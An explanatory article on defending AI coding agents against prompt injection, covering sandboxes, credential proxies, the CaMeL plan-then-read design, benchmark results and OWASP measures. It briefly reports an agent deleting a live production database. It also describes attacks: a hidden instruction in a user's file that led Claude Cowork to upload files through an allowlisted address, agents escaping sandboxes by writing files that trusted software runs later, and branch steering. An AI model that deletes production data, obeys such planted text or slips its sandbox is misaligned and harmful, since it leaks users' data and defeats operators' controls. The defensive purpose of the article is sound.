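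When turned on, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Tools that read files or fetch web pages run in the harness, and servers that supply extra tools run as separate programs on the host. A sandboxed program could therefore print a private file, and injected instructions could direct the model to include the contents in a request made by one of those tools. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says the built-in sandbox isn't enough for fully unattended work and recommends running the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandboxing program.

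According to OpenAI, the cloud version of Codex begins with a setup phase that has access to stored secrets and can use the network to install packages. The system then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline by default. An injection that reaches the agent after setup can't make it read the removed secrets, but hostile code in a package could run during setup, while they are still available.

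Sandboxes also reduce the number of approval prompts, because a harness can run a command without asking if the command can't leave the permitted area. Anthropic found 84% fewer prompts in its internal use of Claude Code, but that figure measures interruptions, not how much harm the sandbox prevented. OpenAI says its sandbox reduces approval fatigue but gives no percentage. Most of the actions in its Codex sample stayed inside the sandbox.

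### Credentials and permitted destinations

When a task needs a credential, the usual precaution is to keep it outside the sandbox, as Cloudflare's Code Mode does. It is often kept in a proxy, a program that passes on network requests. Anthropic built a Git proxy for Claude Code's cloud sessions. Before adding the user's GitHub credential, the proxy checks that the agent is sending changes only to the branch set for the session. Hostile code can still damage that branch, but it can't use the credential on the user's other projects.

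An operator also has to find the credentials already inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that even read-only access to a project can expose passwords in settings files, and suggests copying in only the source files the agent needs.

Attackers can also steal data through network destinations that a sandbox permits. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs its code in a virtual machine that could connect to Anthropic's service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to that account. The proxy filtering the network traffic allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the allowlist.

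Anthropic changed the proxy so that it accepts only the access token issued for that session. The company now advises assuming that an attacker might use any function available at a permitted address. For example, people download packages from GitHub, but anybody can also publish files there, so a rule that permits the whole site permits both. Stricter filtering takes more work. Sandlock can allow downloads from part of a site while blocking uploads, but for encrypted connections the operator has to let the sandbox's proxy decrypt the traffic.

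### Wrong answers and files that run later

Restricting a program's access to files or networks cannot make the totals it gives the finance team correct. The team could compare the totals with the accounting system or recalculate one supplier's invoices by hand. Sandboxes can help more with damaged files. Cowork lets a user share a folder in which the agent can write but not delete, and Sandlock can hold back a program's changes until someone inspects them.

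The agent may also leave behind a file that other software uses later. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel reported for Pillar Security in July 2026 (*The Week of Sandbox Escapes*) that agents in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity could get around their sandboxes. In almost every case, the agent did so by writing something that trusted software outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe. They list the flaws in the first three products as fixed. Google rated the two Antigravity flaws as difficult to exploit and did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

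Google is right that the user must first trust a hostile project, but that trust can't reasonably cover a file the agent hasn't written yet.

Vendors can make known files of this kind read-only. Codex does this for Git's data and its own settings inside the project, and Anthropic's separate sandboxing program blocks changes to several similar files. These protections may miss some files, so Anthropic advises users to review every location the agent could write to after an unattended run. In the spreadsheet example, it is safest to take only the table of totals out of the sandbox and delete everything else.

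### What a sandbox costs

A strict sandbox blocks useful work as well as attacks. A common example is installing packages, which needs a network connection. Wang and Zheng point out that the tests run afterward usually don't. An operator can therefore allow downloads during installation and turn off the network before the agent reads untrusted material, much as Codex does in the cloud. This works less well when the agent discovers halfway through a task that it needs another package.

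When turned on, Codex's network filter blocks addresses on the local machine and private networks by default, which protects a company's internal systems. But if a project's test database or private package store is on the same network, the developer has to add exceptions, which hostile code can also use. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's compromise for its own use of Codex. The company allows expected destinations, blocks some others outright and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

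Some tools don't work in a sandbox. Docker is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests running Docker commands outside it. The project then keeps working, but Docker, which can start other programs and give them access to folders, runs unsandboxed. Stronger isolation can also slow programs down. Anthropic says programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower under gVisor, although pure calculation is hardly affected. In the healthcare deployment, the measured slowdown for reading files was only 20% to 40%, because the files were read from start to finish.

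Isolation can also hide an attack from defenders. Many companies install software that looks for suspicious programs on employees' computers, but it can't monitor programs inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic therefore lets administrators collect activity logs afterwards, but admits this is not the same as live monitoring.

Deployment, the step that puts new software into use, is the hardest to fit inside a sandbox. The agent needs a connection to the live system and permission to change it, and a sandbox that allows both leaves that system exposed. The team could have the agent prepare a change inside the sandbox and let a separate system deploy it after a person approves. That works for a weekly release, but not for an agent that repairs failing servers overnight, when nobody is awake to approve the repair.

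## Can a design stop outside text from deciding what runs?

The simplest way to keep text from a supplier's cell out of a program is to stop the model from writing programs. Instead of writing Python, the finance team's agent could call a few fixed tools, such as one that totals a spreadsheet by month. The model chooses the tool and fills in a file name, a date column and an amount column. Ordinary code then checks that the file is in the working folder and that both columns exist.

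The model needs the column headings to do this, but not the rows, so it doesn't have to see the delivery notes. If another tool does show them to the model, the instructions in the cell could lead it to total the wrong column or misreport the result, but they couldn't make it upload the folder, because no tool does that.

A request with valid values can still return too much data, so Velida limits the health-data agent's date ranges to 365 days and its pages to 50 records. The list of tools is part of the application's source code, and adding one requires a pull request and automated tests, so people can review each tool once, before the agent uses it. The tools have to stay narrow, because one that accepts a formula or a filter expression can reintroduce the interpreter, as Semantic Kernel's hotel search did.

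An agent limited to fixed tools can't do tasks that no developer foresaw. In the harmless turn, the agent rewrote its program to handle the currency signs. With fixed tools, it would have had to report an error and wait for someone to repair the tool. It also couldn't investigate which suppliers raise prices before the end of a quarter unless a developer had built a tool for that. This matters little to a team that asks the same dozen questions every month, but it removes most of the agent's value for a team that bought it to answer unusual questions.

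### Writing the program before reading the data

Other designs keep the flexibility of code but have the model commit to a plan before it reads anything an outsider could have written. The model bases the plan on the user's request and the tool descriptions, so the supplier's text, which it reads later, cannot add a step.

Outside text can still change the values that pass between steps. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the example of a user who wants today's schedule sent to their boss. The plan is to read the calendar and email the boss. Hostile text in a calendar entry can alter the body of the email, but it can't add a second email or change the recipient.

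Many tasks also need a model to read the untrusted text, such as to find a delivery date in a note. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. One plans and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, while the other reads the text but has no tools.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is a Google DeepMind design from 2025 that builds on Willison's idea. Suppose the finance team asks its agent to total a supplier's invoices by month and email the result to Dana, a colleague. The planning model might write this:

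```
rows     = read_spreadsheet("invoices.xlsx")
invoices = ask_reading_model("List each date and amount", rows)
totals   = add_by_month(invoices)
send_email("dana@example.com", totals)
```

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the parts of the system, which would handle this request as follows:

1. The planning model writes the whole program, in a restricted form of Python, from the team's request and the tool descriptions. It hasn't seen the spreadsheet.
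2. A special interpreter runs the first line and stores the rows in a variable. It labels them with their source and with who may read them. The planning model never sees the contents.
3. The reading model receives the rows, including the supplier's cell, and returns dates and amounts. If it follows the cell's instructions, it can return false amounts, but it has no tools and can't change the program.
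4. The interpreter passes the labels on, so it knows that the totals depend on the supplier's spreadsheet.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter applies a rule to the call. The rule might require that the recipient came from the user's request and is allowed to read the data. Dana qualifies, so the email goes out.

The rules are necessary because a fixed program can still use hostile values. If the team had asked the agent to email the contact named in the delivery notes, the supplier could have put any address there. The program would still be the one the planning model wrote, but a rule could block the email because the address came from an untrusted source.

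CaMeL still generates and runs code within one turn, and nobody has to read the program. But the supplier's text can't change the program.

### What the tests found

AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel applications, and plants hostile instructions in the data their tools return. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted it for groups of agents in which one delegates work to others, and ran 949 attacks on each model in each set-up. Each agent in the CaMeL set-up used CaMeL without any rules, so the results measure the effect of separating planning from reading.

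| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

CaMeL greatly reduced successful attacks on the two models that were often fooled. It could hardly improve on GPT-5.5's result, since no attacks succeeded against that model, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as general resistance because stronger attacks might succeed. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses attacks that adapt to the defence. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences tested, but on four of the five models it also reduced success on ordinary tasks the most.

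Some of this loss comes from planning ahead. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the need for another step became clear only after the agent had seen some data. The planning model also has to write code for results it won't see, so the researchers had to add the exact format of every tool's output to the tool descriptions.

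The rules can have even greater drawbacks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. The table combines both models' results and counts only the attack runs that finished.

| | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Rules off | 66 of 96 | 5 of 622 |
| Rules on | 36 of 96 | 0 of 588 |

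The rules stopped the few remaining attacks, but with them the agent completed little more than half as many tasks. That seems a poor tradeoff on this benchmark. It could be a better one against an attacker who knows the design and focuses on changing values, since separation alone doesn't prevent that.

Garby and colleagues also examined which attacks each part of CaMeL can stop. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that a plan for the user's task would never include. Making the plan before reading outside text should defeat these attacks without any rules. In the other 47, the attack could succeed using steps that the task already required.

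*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival design that lets the agent choose each step after seeing earlier results, completed 59. Its rate of successful attacks was low but not the lowest.

AgentDojo may also overstate how well designs that plan ahead work, because its tasks are short. A typical CaMeL plan for it has about five tool calls. Other defences have done worse on less predictable tasks. In *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the GPT-4o agent completed far fewer tasks with each defence tested than with none.

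### Ways around a fixed program

One of AgentDojo's banking tasks asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In Garby and colleagues' tests without rules, CaMeL's planning model sometimes wrote a program that had a branch for every tool and selected among them based on the file's text. This program was in effect a small interpreter for the outsider's text. Although it was fixed before the agent read the file, the text still determined which tools ran.

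Even an ordinary plan can contain a branch that helps an attacker. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that work through a screen. The agents' plans had to anticipate events such as cookie notices, and averaged 41 tool calls. In an attack they call branch steering, the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it because its plan included a step for closing such notices. They tried two extra checks, comparing the screen with the page's underlying structure and asking another model, but neither stopped the attack reliably.

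With large commercial models, the adapted design kept up to 57% of an undefended agent's performance when allowed five attempts per task. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on the first attempt in only 28% of tasks, which is the more relevant figure for a user who needs the right result the first time.

Outside text can also gain the authority of the user's instructions when one agent passes it to another. In an example from Peters-Gill and colleagues, one CaMeL agent reads job applications from a database, another summarises them, and a third sends the summary to a colleague. The first two correctly treat the database text as untrusted. But the summary becomes part of the third agent's instructions, so its planning model treats hostile text from the database as if the user had written it. In the demonstration, the third agent added a step that emailed the applicants' details to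 an outsider.

Their repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering the instruction channel. None of the attacks in the table's benchmark succeeded against this version, and its completion rate on maintenance tasks was only 3.2 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's.

### Can the tracking itself be trusted?

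CaMeL's protection depends on its interpreter labelling every value correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases where it doesn't. For example, a program might change a variable only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that line, and the interpreter leaves the variable labelled as public. A later step can then send the unchanged variable to anyone, revealing that the balance is high.

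The ordinary software around the interpreter has another gap because it retries failed plans. Whether a rule blocked a plan can reveal one small fact about secret data, and an attacker who can cause many retries can combine those facts to recover the whole secret.

The CaMeL paper called a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues responded with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and gave computer-checked proofs that its interpreter tracks data correctly. Their agent, Randori, completed 36 of 48 ordinary banking runs with GPT-5.2, about as many as CaMeL completed without rules. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded.

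In both attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to the instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced those instructions. Randori can complete such tasks because its programs may explicitly mark an untrusted value as acceptable, a step called endorsement. Without endorsement, the agent blocked both attacks but could no longer pay genuine bills this way. Data tracking can establish that an account number came from a file but not whether the file can be trusted, so no proof about the interpreter would remove this problem.

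FIDES, a related design from Microsoft, has the planning model produce one step at a time instead of a single plan, while hiding untrusted results from it. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, FIDES performed about as well as CaMeL but used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL.

### Six patterns compared

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns that apply this principle to different degrees.

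| Pattern | What outside text can still do | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Action selector:** the model chooses from preset actions and never sees their results | Nothing through those results, though a hostile request can influence the choice | Any action nobody prepared, and any follow-up based on results |
| **Plan, then execute:** the model fixes its tool calls before reading data | Change the values passed to those calls | The ability to add a step after seeing a result |
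| **Map-reduce:** a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer for its own document | Tasks that can't be divided by document or answered in a restricted form |
| **Dual LLM:** one model plans, and another without tools reads | Falsify what the reading model returns | The planning model's ability to reason about the text |
| **Code, then execute:** the model writes a whole program first, as in CaMeL | Falsify values and influence existing branches | Steps that the program didn't anticipate |
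| **Context minimisation:** the harness removes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose | Influence the steps before its removal | Replies that depend on the removed details |

Map-reduce would work well for the supplier's spreadsheet if a separate model read each row and could return only a date and a number. Ordinary code could then add up the amounts. Hostile text in a row could change that row's amount, but not another supplier's. The supplier could already falsify its own amount by sending a false invoice.

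One case study in *Design Patterns* resembles the finance analyst's reporting page. An agent answers questions by querying a database and writing Python to analyse the results. In the safer version, the generated code processes the rows and no model reads them. The agent can still produce a total or a chart, but it cannot look at the result and decide it needs another query. The person asking the question can still attempt an injection, so the researchers also put the Python in a sandbox.

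### Why open-ended coding is harder

These designs work best when the request determines the steps. Suppose the analyst asks a coding agent to set up and run the invoice-matching program from a stranger's repository. Before reading the project, the planning model can't determine which language the program uses, which packages it needs or how to start it.

The model could write a program that opens the README, has the reading model find the setup command, and passes that command to a shell. The program is fixed in advance, but the stranger who wrote the README still decides what runs, because the shell executes the command taken from that file. A rule could block the command because of where it came from, but then the task fails. Requiring the analyst to approve the command instead would bring back the approval prompt.

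The team still needs a sandbox even if the request names the command, because CaMeL's interpreter can track the text of `npm test` but not what the project's test scripts do once a shell has started them.

The safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found for a software engineering agent doesn't let the agent read outside code or documentation directly. Another model reads them and writes a strictly formatted description of the available functions, with limits such as 30 characters for a name. Hostile instructions are unlikely to survive the conversion, but the agent also loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on, and it couldn't find a bug in outside code if it saw only the functions' names.

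Attacks succeed more often when requests are vague, even outside coding. In the AutoDojo tests, Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user left to outside content. Standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini with no defence succeeded in 87.5% of cases where that content determined what to do, such as "do everything on my to-do list", compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two groups with more precise requests. Asking an agent to "follow the setup instructions" is like the to-do list request, because outside content again determines what the agent does.

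A team can make some coding tasks fit this design by treating code that its own members wrote and reviewed as trusted, and letting the planning model read that code. This helps with tasks such as renaming a function or updating an internal report. It helps less with a project that includes hundreds of outside packages, because the team would also have to decide which of those to trust.

### OWASP's measures and the evidence for them

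OWASP's recommendations for unexpected code execution combine several of these ideas with ordinary security practice. The table groups measures that Velida quotes from OWASP's entry and compares them with the evidence for each.

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Validate model output before using it | Case evidence: stricter checks closed the known path in Semantic Kernel's hotel search |
| Ban `eval()`, use safe interpreters and track untrusted data | Benchmarks: CaMeL and Randori stopped nearly all attacks, and CaMeL's rules also blocked many ordinary tasks |
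| Separate code generation from execution with validation gates | Benchmarks of both parts: CaMeL for the separation, and checkers such as CARE for the gates |
| Run code in a sandbox, never as the root user, with limited files and network access | Escape demonstrations and records of flaws, which reveal weak points but not how much harm sandboxes prevent |
| Require human approval for elevated runs | An experiment with discouraging results: Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands |
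| Keep the allowlist for automatic execution under version control | Indirect evidence: many users' own lists permit whole interpreters, which a colleague might question |
| Keep agents away from production systems and test their code first | Case evidence, such as the live database that Replit's agent deleted |

Velida's agent meets the requirement for a gate because it generates no code. For an agent that generates code, a gate is a check that the program must pass before any of it runs. CARE checks individual shell commands this way, but it has to estimate what each command will do.

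A gate can be stricter when the program is written in a small language. Nikolaou and colleagues built such a gate, CaMeLoT, for CaMeL's restricted Python. It maps the steps the plan could take and labels the values that depend on untrusted data. A model checker then tests every path through the map for violations of a rule, such as a ban on payments whose recipient or amount came from untrusted text.

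If the checker finds such a path, CaMeLoT sends the path back to the planning model, which can repair the plan. No tool has run yet, so there is nothing to undo. CaMeL's rules would also stop the payment, but only when the program reached it, perhaps after earlier steps had changed something. CaMeLoT simplifies loops in order to cover every path, so it may reject some safe plans. CaMeL still has to enforce any rule that depends on actual values, such as a payment limit applied to an amount in an invoice.

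Any gate has to check the same program that later runs. CaMeL makes this fairly easy, because the plan is complete before the agent reads outside data. A coding agent's gate would have to check both each command and any script it runs, and the harness would then have to prevent changes to the script until the run ends.
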